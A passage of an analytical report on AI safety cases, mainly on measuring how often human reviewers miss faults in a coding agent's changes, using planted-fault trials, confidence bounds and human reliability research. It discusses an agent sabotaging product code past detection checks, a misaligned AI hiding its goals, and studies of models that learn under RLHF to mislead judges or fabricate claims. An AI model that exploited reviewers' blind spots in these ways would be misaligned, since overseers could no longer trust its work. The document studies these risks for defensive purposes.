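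Whether a false assumption is useful depends on its purpose. An economist explaining total car sales can treat buyers as perfectly rational because their individual quirks cancel out, but a psychologist studying why teenage boys like flashy cars cannot make that assumption, because those quirks are the subject of the study.

Elgin (2020), in *Replies*, adds that people should accept a felicitous falsehood as something to reason with, without believing it, and should use it only where its difference from the truth does not matter. They also cannot freely combine such falsehoods. For example, physicists can usefully model an atomic nucleus as a liquid drop or as a rigid shell, but not as both at once. Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, points out that facts can still count against a theory built this way, because the theory has testable consequences.

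Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, applies the idea to assurance cases. Hazard analyses and risk models all leave things out, and Bloomfield argues that these omissions are part of what makes them useful. In Assurance 2.0, felicitous falsehoods tend to sit in a model's assumptions or in the way an argument divides a claim into parts, where side-claims can justify them. Bloomfield concedes that the method still needs a more explicit way to represent them. Barrett and colleagues turn this into a procedure in which they search a safety case for statements that might be felicitous falsehoods and decide whether each one qualifies, is a useful assumption, or should count as a defeater.

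An assumption is a statement that people reason from whether or not it turns out to be true. For example, "Next year's changes will be about as hard to review as last year's" is an assumption that may well be correct. A felicitous falsehood is a deliberate inaccuracy that helps people understand something. It makes sense to ask whether an assumption is true, but a felicitous falsehood is already known to be false, so the useful questions are how inaccurate it is and whether the inaccuracy matters.

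Barrett and colleagues do not always distinguish felicitous falsehoods from assumptions. They also applied their method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and classed as a felicitous falsehood the statement that a powerful misaligned AI should be modelled as hiding its misalignment until it is confident of winning. Nobody knows this to be false, so by their own definition it looks more like an assumption. If the label is applied this loosely, authors could use it to avoid defending any premise.

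### Whether "the reviewer is reliable" can qualify

Assuming that the reviewer is perfect can arguably be useful even though the assumption is false. It lets the company look for harm that would happen even with a perfect reviewer, such as damage the agent does without submitting any code. Biologists assume an infinite population for the same reason, to remove one source of trouble and reveal the others. The assumption may also be good enough when a person's verdicts train a system, if the errors are random and roughly cancel out, as the quirks of car buyers do. And where faults are easy to fix, the company might make the same decision whether the reviewer missed two of them or 20.

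The case against the false premise is stronger when the premise is supposed to show that approved changes are safe. Missed faults are then the subject of the argument, as quirks are for a psychologist, and they do not cancel each other out in review.

Combining simplifications is also risky. It might be harmless to treat the agent as faultless if a good reviewer checks its work, or to treat the reviewer as perfect if the agent hardly ever makes serious mistakes. A safety case that does both excludes by assumption the possibility that the agent makes a serious mistake and the reviewer misses it.

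The company also needs a falsehood less than a physicist does. In "True Enough", a short statement of the position in her 2017 book of the same name, Elgin observes that scientists expect to replace their current models with better models, not with the unvarnished truth. One of her critics, Tamer Nawar, suggested making the gas law true by putting "approximately" in front of it. Elgin replied that the qualified statement cannot always replace the original in a calculation. "The reviewer is approximately reliable" has the same problem, because it is no more definite than "the reviewer usually catches serious faults". But an error bound can be literally true, and the company can calculate with it.

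Elgin holds that a falsehood is harmless where its inaccuracy makes no difference. The company should therefore test its premise by asking whether its decision would change if the premise were as inaccurate as the evidence allows.

Suppose the company would use the agent as long as no more than ten serious faults a year went live on average, and a trial shows that the reviewer misses between 2% and 8% of them. If the agent submits 100 faulty changes a year, the trial implies that at most eight would go live on average. That is within the limit, so the company can treat the reviewer as reliable for this decision. If the trial was so small that the miss rate could be 15%, the decision changes and the premise fails. The premise also fails if the agent might submit 200 faulty changes a year, because 8% of 200 is 16. If the company has only its review log, it has to allow for the possibility that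 the reviewer misses every fault.

If the company would not accept even one serious fault in the code, any imperfection changes the decision, so the premise can never pass.

Passing the test takes the same evidence as supporting an error bound, so the company saves no work by assuming the false premise "the reviewer is reliable." That phrase is best kept as shorthand in a summary, while the argument itself states the bound.

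### The oversight premise in the RobotCorp trial

RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people and wants to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. In the trial by Barrett and colleagues, four people spent 12 weeks playing the experts who write the safety case and the managers who rely on it. Their top claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. They defined unacceptable harm as any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million.

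The team began with DeepMind's safety case, which assumed that ordinary oversight works as well on an AI system as on human employees. They tested this premise and three other statements in the case as possible felicitous falsehoods, but none qualified. The team withdrew the oversight premise, and the other three statements became defeaters because they lacked evidence.

The software company's warrant is too easy to refute. The inherited premise, "oversight works as well on the agent", had the opposite problem: it contained no quantity, so nothing RobotCorp could measure would refute it. Barrett and colleagues concluded that an argument that cannot fail does not help the case. A company could probably make the comparison testable by planting the same sabotage in changes from employees and from the agent, and comparing how often reviewers caught it.

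The team replaced the false premise with a claim about detection. RobotCorp's checks must stop at least a share E of deliberately planted harmful changes before they enter the product code, with a false-alarm rate the developers can sustain. Without the limit on false alarms, a system that blocked every change would score 100%. The claim specifies an opponent that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, can read the whole codebase and the review process, and can spread an attack over many changes, but cannot alter the systems that do the checking. The checks include tracing each change to an approved request, running varied automated tools, analyzing changes in combination, and having two people review changes.

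The new premise combines three of the rewrites. It sets a bound, covers only product code, and applies only to a named version of the model with named supporting software and permissions. After any update, the agent can propose changes but cannot merge them until RobotCorp has retested it.

Barrett and colleagues list ten defeaters relevant to oversight and consider four of them cancelled, because the case no longer assumes that a human reviewer can outsmart the agent. One of the four is that the agent's descriptions of its own changes may sway reviewers. "Cancelled" seems too strong, because each of these doubts is still a reason why the detection rate might turn out low, even though none refutes the premise any longer. The doubt about descriptions also appears elsewhere in the case as an open defeater.

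The team never gave E a value, and RobotCorp, being fictional, had gathered no evidence about its new checks. A rough calculation shows how high E might need to be. The case allows a 1 in 40,000 chance of harm from sabotaged product code. If the agent attempted sabotage once in the three months, and the robots' physical safeguards independently stopped 99% of the resulting harm, the checks could miss only one attempt in 400, so E would have to be at least 99.75%. With ten attempts, E would have to be about 99.98%.

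The 1 in 40,000 figure is doubtful. It is the case's entire allowance for scheming, so it leaves nothing for harm the agent might do directly to RobotCorp's own systems. The team had not yet divided the allowance, and it had no derivation for the overall target of 1 in 10,000. It also had not shown that the checks would fail independently, which the argument requires. Having several automated tools adds little if they all overlook the same kind of fault.

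Because of these gaps, Barrett and colleagues changed the decision that the case had to support, from whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to whether it should keep paying for the checks and the evidence that a later deployment decision would need. Even the new decision lacked an important input, because nobody had estimated what the checks would cost or how much work the false alarms would delay.

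## Measuring how often the judge is wrong

The software company's review log cannot establish the premise that the reviewer misses at most 5% of serious faults. To count misses, the company has to show the reviewer some changes it already knows are faulty.

### Tests with planted faults

In a planted-fault test, someone other than the reviewer puts serious faults into sound changes and mixes the altered changes with the agent's ordinary work. The reviewer reviews everything as usual, without knowing which changes are tests, and the company counts how many planted faults the reviewer approves. An automatic block keeps the test changes from going live. The faults can come from past incidents, from specialists who write new ones, or from a program that makes small harmful edits to working code. They should be as hard to spot as the agent's own faults and come in a similar mix, or the measured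 rate may not hold in real use.

The company should count a miss whenever the reviewer approves a faulty change, even if the reviewer noticed something odd about it. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), says that error detection works only if the errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available interventions are effective. Spotting a fault does not improve safety if the reviewer has no authority to delay the release.

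Suppose the company plants 300 faults and the reviewer approves 60 of them. The miss rate is 20%, so the 5% premise is false. The company can also use this result to estimate the other figure it lacked, the number of faulty changes the agent submits. If 80 of last year's rejected changes contained a serious fault, and the reviewer catches about 80% of such faults, the agent submitted about 100 faulty changes. This estimate assumes that somebody has checked which rejections were justified, and that real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones.

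The company then limits the reviewer to 30 changes a day, trains them on the kinds of fault they missed, and runs another trial with 300 new faults. This time the reviewer misses 8, or 2.7%.

### What 8 misses in 300 can support

The reviewer may have been lucky, so the true miss rate could be higher than 2.7%. The usual way to allow for luck is a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. This is the miss rate p at which a result this good, 8 misses or fewer, would happen only 5% of the time:

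P(8 or fewer misses in 300) = Σ C(300, k) pᵏ (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing over k from 0 to 8.

The solution is about 4.8%, so the trial supports "misses at most 5%", but only just. Either a ninth miss or a confidence level of 97.5% instead of 95% would have raised the bound to about 5.2%.

The 95% means that a company that tested many reviewers this way would set the bound too low for at most about one in 20 of them. It does not mean that anyone should be 95% sure the bound holds for this particular reviewer, because how sure someone should be also depends on things other than the trial.

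The 95% confidence also no longer holds if the company repeats the trial until it passes. A reviewer whose true miss rate is 5% has about a 3% chance of missing 8 or fewer of 300 faults in one trial, but about a 29% chance of doing so at least once in ten trials. It is reasonable to test again after a real change to the reviewing, but the company should still choose the number of faults and the pass mark in advance, and report every trial in its safety case, including the one with 60 misses.

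The calculation also assumes that each of the 300 faults is an independent test of the reviewer. If they are 30 variations on each of ten faults, a reviewer who understands those ten will do well on all 300, and the trial provides much weaker evidence than 300 independent faults would.

If a reviewer catches all n planted faults, the 95% upper confidence bound on the reviewer's miss rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A reviewer with miss rate p catches all n faults with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, if the reviewer catches all of 300 planted faults, the upper bound is about 1%.

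To have a good chance of a year in which no serious fault goes live, the company would have to show that the judge's miss rate is about one in 1,000. By the rule of three, the judge would have to catch about 3,000 planted faults without missing any, and each miss would make the trial longer.

| Miss rate to be shown, with 95% confidence | Faults needed if none missed | If one missed | If three missed |
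|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% | 60 | 95 | 155 |
| At most 1% | 300 | 475 | 775 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 7,750 |

Even a reviewer who misses only one fault in 10,000, ten times better than claimed, would have about a one-in-four chance of missing at least one of the 3,000. The trial would also be slow. If one change in ten is a test and the reviewer reads 30 changes a day, 300 planted faults take 100 working days and 3,000 take about four years. By then the company would probably be using a different agent. RobotCorp, whose checks had to stop at least 99.75% of sabotage attempts, would need to plant about 1,200 attacks and catch every one.

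The reviewer may also miss one kind of fault much more often than the overall rate suggests. Suppose the 300 faults included 50 each of six kinds, and all 8 misses were faults in which two processes interfere with each other. The reviewer missed 16% of that kind, with an upper bound of about 27%. For each of the other kinds, no misses in 50 gives a bound of about 6%, so the trial does not establish the 5% figure for any single kind of fault. The overall bound still holds for the mix of faults in the trial. But if the agent came to make more interference faults, more of them would get past the reviewer, even if the reviewer's skill stayed the same. The company could run a larger trial of that kind, or send changes that carry this risk to a specialist.

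### Estimating errors from the task and its conditions

Nuclear engineers cannot stage thousands of real emergencies to see how often control-room staff make mistakes, so they use human reliability analysis (HRA), which estimates the chance of an error based on the type of task and the working conditions. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, says these methods rest on two principles. Any task has some chance of failure even in the best achievable conditions, and worse conditions raise that chance.

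*Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) found 35 methods that might be relevant to major hazards and judged 17 of them potentially useful. One of the best known is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain developed at Sandia National Laboratories. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists error probabilities for small actions. An analyst breaks a task into such actions, looks up a probability for each, adjusts it for local conditions such as stress or poor equipment, and allows for one error making another more likely. The analyst then draws a tree that branches into success and failure at each action, and adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in failure.

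Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer has a 0.001 chance of opening the wrong version of a change, a 0.01 chance of skipping one of its files, and a 0.003 chance of misreading the test results. If any of these slips ruins the review and they are independent, the chance of a ruined review is 1 − (0.999 × 0.99 × 0.997), or just under 0.014. Adding the three numbers gives almost the same answer, and the handbook allows this shortcut when every probability is 0.01 or less. Breaking a review into steps works best for slips in procedure, but most of the reviewer's misses probably come from reading the right code carefully and failing to see what is wrong with it.

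The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams proposed in 1985, is quicker and treats the task as a whole. An assessor picks one of nine general types of task, each with a base error probability, and then decides which of 38 "error-producing conditions" are present. Every condition has a maximum multiplier, M. The assessor judges what proportion of that maximum effect applies, A, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is:

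error probability = base probability × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

Code review resembles the HEART task type "complex task requiring high level of comprehension and skill", which has a base probability of 0.16. UKOPA (2007), the British pipeline operators' association, lists a multiplier of 11 for shortage of time. Boredom has a multiplier of about 1.4. If an assessor thinks that a tenth of the full effect of time shortage applies to the company's reviewer, and half the full effect of boredom, the result is:

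0.16 × [(11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1] × [(1.4 − 1) × 0.5 + 1] = 0.16 × 2.0 × 1.2 ≈ 0.38.

So HEART predicts that this reviewer would miss about 38% of serious faults, nearly twice the 20% in the company's original trial. A colleague might reasonably add a tenth of the effect of a low "signal to noise" ratio, because serious faults are rare among so many sound changes. UKOPA lists a multiplier of 10 for this condition, so a tenth of its effect multiplies the estimate by 1.9, to 73%. If the full effect of time shortage applied, the formula would give 1.76, which assessors would cut to 1, the highest possible probability.

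The base probability alone is more than three times the company's 5% limit, so no HEART calculation for this type of task could support the premise, even under ideal working conditions. The trial with 8 misses is much better evidence about this reviewer.

The multipliers rest on uneven evidence. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked them against about 25,000 papers and other sources, of which only 180 met their standards. They required at least ten participants in each condition, people representative of the working population, and usable counts of errors. They revised six of the 38 conditions and left the other 32 unchanged, in some cases because nothing new contradicted the old figure. They also added distraction, with a multiplier of up to four, and time of day, with a multiplier of 2.4 between the best hour (about 4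 p.m.) and the worst (about 3 a.m.). Williams was checking his own method, but he and Bell openly acknowledge the gaps. They say that any doubts concern the size of the effects, not whether they exist.

### How accurate the estimates are

The most favourable evidence comes from a 1997 study by Barry Kirwan and colleagues, which Bell and Holroyd summarise. Thirty practitioners each assessed 30 tasks whose true error rates the researchers knew. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a quick method from the nuclear industry. For all three methods the estimates correlated significantly with the true rates, and no method did best. Kirwan and colleagues called the accuracy reasonable but wanted practitioners to apply the methods more consistently. A correlation mainly shows that assessors can tell error-prone tasks from safe ones, whereas a claim of "at most 5%" depends on the actual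 error rate. Estimates that were all five times too high would correlate just as well.

Analysts often disagree about that level. *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring and Joe, 2014) describes a European exercise from the 1980s in which teams at first could not compare their results because they had identified different errors. When the organisers gave every team the same error to assess, the answers still varied considerably. Teams that broke the task into finer steps got lower probabilities, some unrealistically low, because they had not properly allowed for links between the steps. The organisers finally had to prescribe the steps as well.

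Two later studies compared predictions with the performance of real crews in nuclear plant simulators. According to the NRC, the international study involved 13 teams and 13 methods, with all teams given the same information. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* puts the spread of the results at close to three orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between one error in ten attempts and one in 10,000. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) explain in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* that it was hard to tell whether the methods or the analysts had caused the differences, because only one method was used by more than one team.

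The American follow-up therefore gave each of four methods to two teams, while a ninth team used a hybrid. The analysts could also visit the plant and interview its trainers. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that teams using the same method now mostly differed by a factor of ten or less, and that most teams ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty. But many teams underestimated the hardest task, which all four crews failed. They also disagreed widely about the easiest one, apparently because analysts have no agreed error rate for good conditions. The paper attributes much of the variation between teams to choices the methods leave open, such as which conditions to count and when to assume a crew will notice and correct its own mistake.

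The simulator tests had too few crews to show much about whose probabilities were right. All three crews that attempted the easiest task succeeded, but at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%.

A factor of ten may be tolerable when engineers are deciding which of a plant's many tasks to worry about. For the software company, it could mean that one analyst estimates a 2% miss rate and another 20%, with the premise true on only one of those estimates. HRA is more useful to the company for planning trials than for estimating the miss rate. Time shortage has a far larger multiplier than boredom, so the company should plant some faults on the busiest days before trying to make the work more interesting.

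The company cannot take its reviewer's miss rate from research on AI oversight either. DeepMind tested how often models could sway people undetected, not how often a reviewer approves faulty code. Gaube and colleagues cite studies in which overseers failed to detect inaccurate outputs or introduced errors of their own, but they conclude that the conditions for effective oversight are "yet to be understood". They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and that varies between workplaces, so the company would have to measure its own reviewer even if someone had published a miss rate for code review.

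### When there is no answer key

Planted faults work because the company knows the right verdict in advance. For many judgments, such as whether a research proposal is promising or which of two essays is better, nobody knows the right verdict. A common substitute is to give the same cases to two judges and count how often they agree.

If two reviewers give opposite verdicts on 10% of changes, one of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates average at least 5%. The company learns much less from agreement, because two people can make the same mistake. Two reviewers with the same training might miss the same 20 faults a year and agree on every change.

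Agreement can also look high when the judges are poor. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of serious faults and wrongly reject 5% of sound changes, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on about 90% of the agent's changes. But each approves about 94% of changes, and two people who approved 94% at random would agree 89% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. These reviewers score only about 0.1. If they shared all their errors, they would score 1, but each would still miss 20% of serious faults.

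A better reference is a panel of specialists who have days instead of minutes for each case and can run the code and argue about it. The company could ask the panel to re-examine 1,000 changes chosen at random from the 9,425 that its reviewer approved in the original year. Since 20 of the 9,425 contain a serious fault, the panel would find about two if it overlooked nothing. From two faults in 1,000, the company would estimate about 19 in all the approved changes, with an upper bound of about 59. That margin is wide for such expensive work, but the estimate is based on real faults in live software rather than invented ones.

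The panel's mistakes can make the reviewer look more accurate. Suppose a panel examines 100 faulty changes, of which the reviewer missed 20. If the panel overlooks ten of those 20, it will record 90 faulty changes and ten misses, a miss rate of 11% instead of 20%. A hurried reviewer is likely to miss the same faults that a careful panel overlooks, so this kind of error usually makes the measured miss rate too low. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, note that safety analysis gives experts' opinions more weight than other people's, and they ask when such judgments are valid. The company could test the panel's judgments by planting a few known faults among its cases too.

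### The tender-evaluation study

Lee and colleagues tried their approach to safety cases on a problem with no answer key. In the government process they studied, two people independently score each supplier's bid for a contract, then discuss any discrepancy or take it to a third party. A pilot system replaced one of the two people with GPT-4o, an AI model given the bid and the scoring rules in its prompt. The developers did not train it on past decisions, because it might then have agreed with the human reviewers only by copying them.

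No bid has a definitively correct score, so Lee and colleagues argued that the new process was no worse than the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of one human and the AI 2.8% of the time. The limit was 5%. They concluded that the government could safely adopt the AI reviewer if it continued to monitor agreement and fairness.

The figures support only the narrower conclusion that, on these bids, the AI disagreed with a human reviewer about as often as another human did. Lee and colleagues say that they measured consistency, not correctness. If the AI and the human reviewers all favoured long, polished bids over better ones, the inconsistency rate would stay low and the wrong suppliers would win. An AI that copied the human reviewer would have an inconsistency rate of 0%, but it would be worthless as a second opinion.

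Lee and colleagues also use their 5% limit in two ways. They define it as the largest acceptable difference between the two processes, but compare it with the AI's own rate of 2.8%. The difference was −0.2 percentage points, well inside the limit. But a 5-point limit on the difference would also have allowed an AI–human inconsistency rate of up to 8%, and it is doubtful that a government would call that no worse than 3%.

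Lee and colleagues report 95% confidence that the AI's rate of inconsistent bids is below 5%, but they do not give the counts used to calculate this. If each bid counted once, 2.8% of 200 would be between five and six bids. Five inconsistent bids would give an upper bound of about 5.2%, and six would give about 5.8%, both above 5%. The actual analysis may have used several scores for each bid, which could justify a tighter bound if those scores were independent enough.

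Because the bids were synthetic, the study could also have tested some kinds of correctness. It could have included bids with a compulsory document missing or an arithmetic error in the price, and counted how often each reviewer noticed. That would have given a miss rate for both the AI and the human reviewers on the parts of the job that have right answers, though it would not have settled which bid offered the best value.

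## Why a measured error rate may not hold in use

In the software company's second trial, the reviewer missed 8 of 300 planted faults, which only just supports the premise "misses at most 5%". The result comes from one reviewer reading one agent's changes when about one change in nine contained a fault. In ordinary use, only one change in a hundred does, the reviewer has had months to grow used to the agent, and a new version of the agent may make different mistakes. Each difference can raise the miss rate without anyone noticing.

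### Rare faults

People miss things more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured it in 2005 with images somewhat like baggage X-rays. Researchers have since found it in searches for road hazards, in mammograms and in pictures of skin lesions, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

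In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff doubted that people generally miss more targets when targets are rare. They had 20 people look for tools among pictures of other objects, and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer. For that half, rarity made no statistically significant difference to how often they missed a tool. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often notice a rare target just after pressing "absent" out of habit. They thought radiologists were unlikely to make this mistake, because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

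In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, and seven of the 15 missed cancers were found by all six.

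| Experiment | Missed when half the cases had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 7% | 30% (targets in 1% of cases) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 31% (2% of cases) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% (2% of cases) |
| Evans and colleagues | 12% | 30% (about 1% of cases) |

The radiologists also knew that the second session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. The cause hardly matters for a safety case, because a test in which half the cases were positive still made the radiologists look much better than they were at work.

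Such a test would tempt the software company, because reviewing 600 changes, 300 of them faulty, would take only 20 working days. Its actual trial was more realistic, with faults in about 11% of changes, but that is still far above 1%. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people who could not correct themselves missed 19% of targets when targets appeared in 10% of cases, and 31% when they appeared in 2%. If the reviewer's miss rate rose in the same proportion, the measured 2.7% would become 4.4%, and the upper bound would rise from 4.8% to nearly 8%. Reading code is not much like scanning a picture, so the real increase could be smaller or larger. The safety case has to include either a measurement of the increase or a margin for it.

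A particular kind of fault can be far rarer than faults in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A kind of fault that turns up in ten of the company's 10,000 changes, or 0.1% of them, is also below that 0.15% threshold.

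The company could run its trial at a realistic rate, with one planted fault per 100 changes, but planting 300 faults would then take about four years. It would be more practical to keep planting faults at the trial's rate permanently, so that the trial's conditions become the working conditions. Many countries require something similar in airports, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to train and monitor screeners. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find the real ones. Students looked for target letters that rarely appeared among similar ones, and the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target. In one experiment with 32 students, misses of real targets fell from 32% to 24%, with no significant change in false alarms.

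But planting has limits. Students who searched for two letters, but saw only one of them in the planted displays, got no better at finding the other. Planted login faults may therefore not help the reviewer spot two processes interfering with each other. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the remedy, which used bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms. Planting also takes up working time. If three of the reviewer's 30 daily changes are tests, the reviewer checks about 6,750 real changes a year instead of 7,500.

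The planted changes must also look genuine, because a reviewer who learns to recognise them will do well on them and may check everything else less carefully. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case, but disguising the cases required invented names, case histories and records.

### Trust and attention

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) suggest that every satisfactory result encourages people to rely on a system a little more, while serious failures may be too rare to correct them. They call the gap between actual and justified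 reliance "calibration debt". They offer the idea as a perspective and have not measured it, but it fits the reviewer's position well, since a quick approval turns out fine for 99 of every 100 changes.

In an experiment close to the review example, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six small Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it contained a "silent" defect that passed the check, although the instructions had warned that the check covered only basic functions. Participants missed 43 of 71 silent defects (61%). After 34 of those misses they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they caught one.

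A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This pattern is only a hint, because the numbers are small and the overall catch rate was about the same before a visible failure as after it. If the pattern is real, the extra care would probably fade before the company's reviewer reached the next faulty change, since the reviewer reads about 99 sound changes for every faulty one.

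The 61% figure does not transfer directly to professional reviewers. Most participants rated their own Python as intermediate, and the seven advanced programmers caught 57% of the silent defects. On the other hand, two-thirds of the tasks contained some defect, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than the company's reviewer does. The experiment does rule out treating the reviewer's own assurance as evidence that the approved changes are sound. The company needs to measure how often its reviewer catches planted faults that pass every automatic test, including some that come after a long run of sound changes.

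Attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people complete 1,420 searches each, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether they had been thinking about something else. They attribute most of the low-prevalence effect to mind wandering. The displays stayed on the screen, as a code change does during review, and people still missed targets. Much of the older research on vigilance used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. If Dewis and colleagues are right, shorter sessions might help more than warnings to be careful, though they did not test this.

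### Workload

In the coding experiment, participants who caught a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairing the defect, so the figures do not prove that slower reading catches more. They still make a daily limit on changes per reviewer look sensible, since a reviewer with 30 changes in an eight-hour day has 16 minutes for each, and one with 60 has eight.

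Limiting a judge's daily load addresses hurry, but it may not prevent the misses that occur because faults are rare. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies for this low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to respond more slowly, without success. The company should therefore plant faults at several daily loads and set the limit where the miss rate is still acceptable, since a limit that sounds cautious may not be low enough.

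Better tools may not make human judges more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work. People given a step-by-step record of the agent's actions overlooked small errors with large effects. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents as they work because checking finished output is unreliable. These results complicate that argument, because seeing more of the process does not help much if people cannot pick out the step that matters.

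A system's accuracy also doesn't reliably predict how much of its work people will need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Replacing the company's agent with one of similar accuracy could therefore overload the reviewer.

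### Loss of skill

A reviewer who no longer writes code may gradually get worse at judging it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI system through practice, and that the system now does the work that gave them that practice. It recommends that people regularly work without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot.

Reviewers could plausibly lose skill, but the article does not measure whether they do. In the coding experiment, the catch rate for silent defects was 17% among beginners and 57% among advanced programmers, so a loss of skill would matter if it happened. The experiment did not follow anyone over time, but frequent users of AI agents did no worse than infrequent users, which counts slightly against a rapid decline.

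A company could repeat the trials to find out whether its reviewer's skill is declining, but this would be slow. If the reviewer missed 9 of 300 faults one year and 18 of 300 the next, that would be only borderline evidence of a real decline. Meanwhile, practice without the agent is a reasonable precaution, but the safety case should not claim that this practice preserves the reviewer's skill until the company has compared results with and without it.

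### Training that rewards approval

An agent trained on human approval may learn to make the errors that its judge overlooks, even if nobody intends it. A mild version has appeared in ordinary products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues in which human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on those preferences sometimes led models to agree with users rather than tell the truth. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became excessively flattering.

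In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually means training a system against a model of human verdicts. In their programming test, ten students had up to ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They misjudged 31.3% of the original model's programs and 45.7% of the trained model's. Approvals rose by 14 percentage points while correctness barely improved. The trained model wrote less readable programs with fewer of the common errors that people look for, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

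Researchers now disagree about how far ordinary training caused this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious bugs in a companion experiment on answering questions about long stories. The software cut the stories so short that the model usually could not have known the answer, and the reward model never saw the story. Under those conditions, the model could earn a reward only by arguing persuasively. In the one setting Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward.

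They did not rerun the programming experiment, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and they did not repeat the human tests. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. So the 2024 figures are weak evidence about what a well-run training process does, but better evidence that the same judges can have very different error rates on two versions of a model. A company that buys its agent from a supplier cannot easily tell whether the training had bugs, so it should take that possibility seriously.

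Later experiments show the effect of this incentive more clearly, though they use AI models in place of people. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, rewarding them for how far they moved a simulated juror toward conviction. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, so an automated auditor could identify invented claims. Against an initially doubtful juror, the prosecutor invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards. Training against a neutral juror produced less fabrication, which suggests that a more sceptical judge is not enough to prevent fabrication if the reward still depends only on persuasion.

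Wei and colleagues reduced the problem most when they combined guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for misconduct. The penalty depends on an auditor recognising the misconduct, so the auditor is another judge whose misses the system might learn to exploit.

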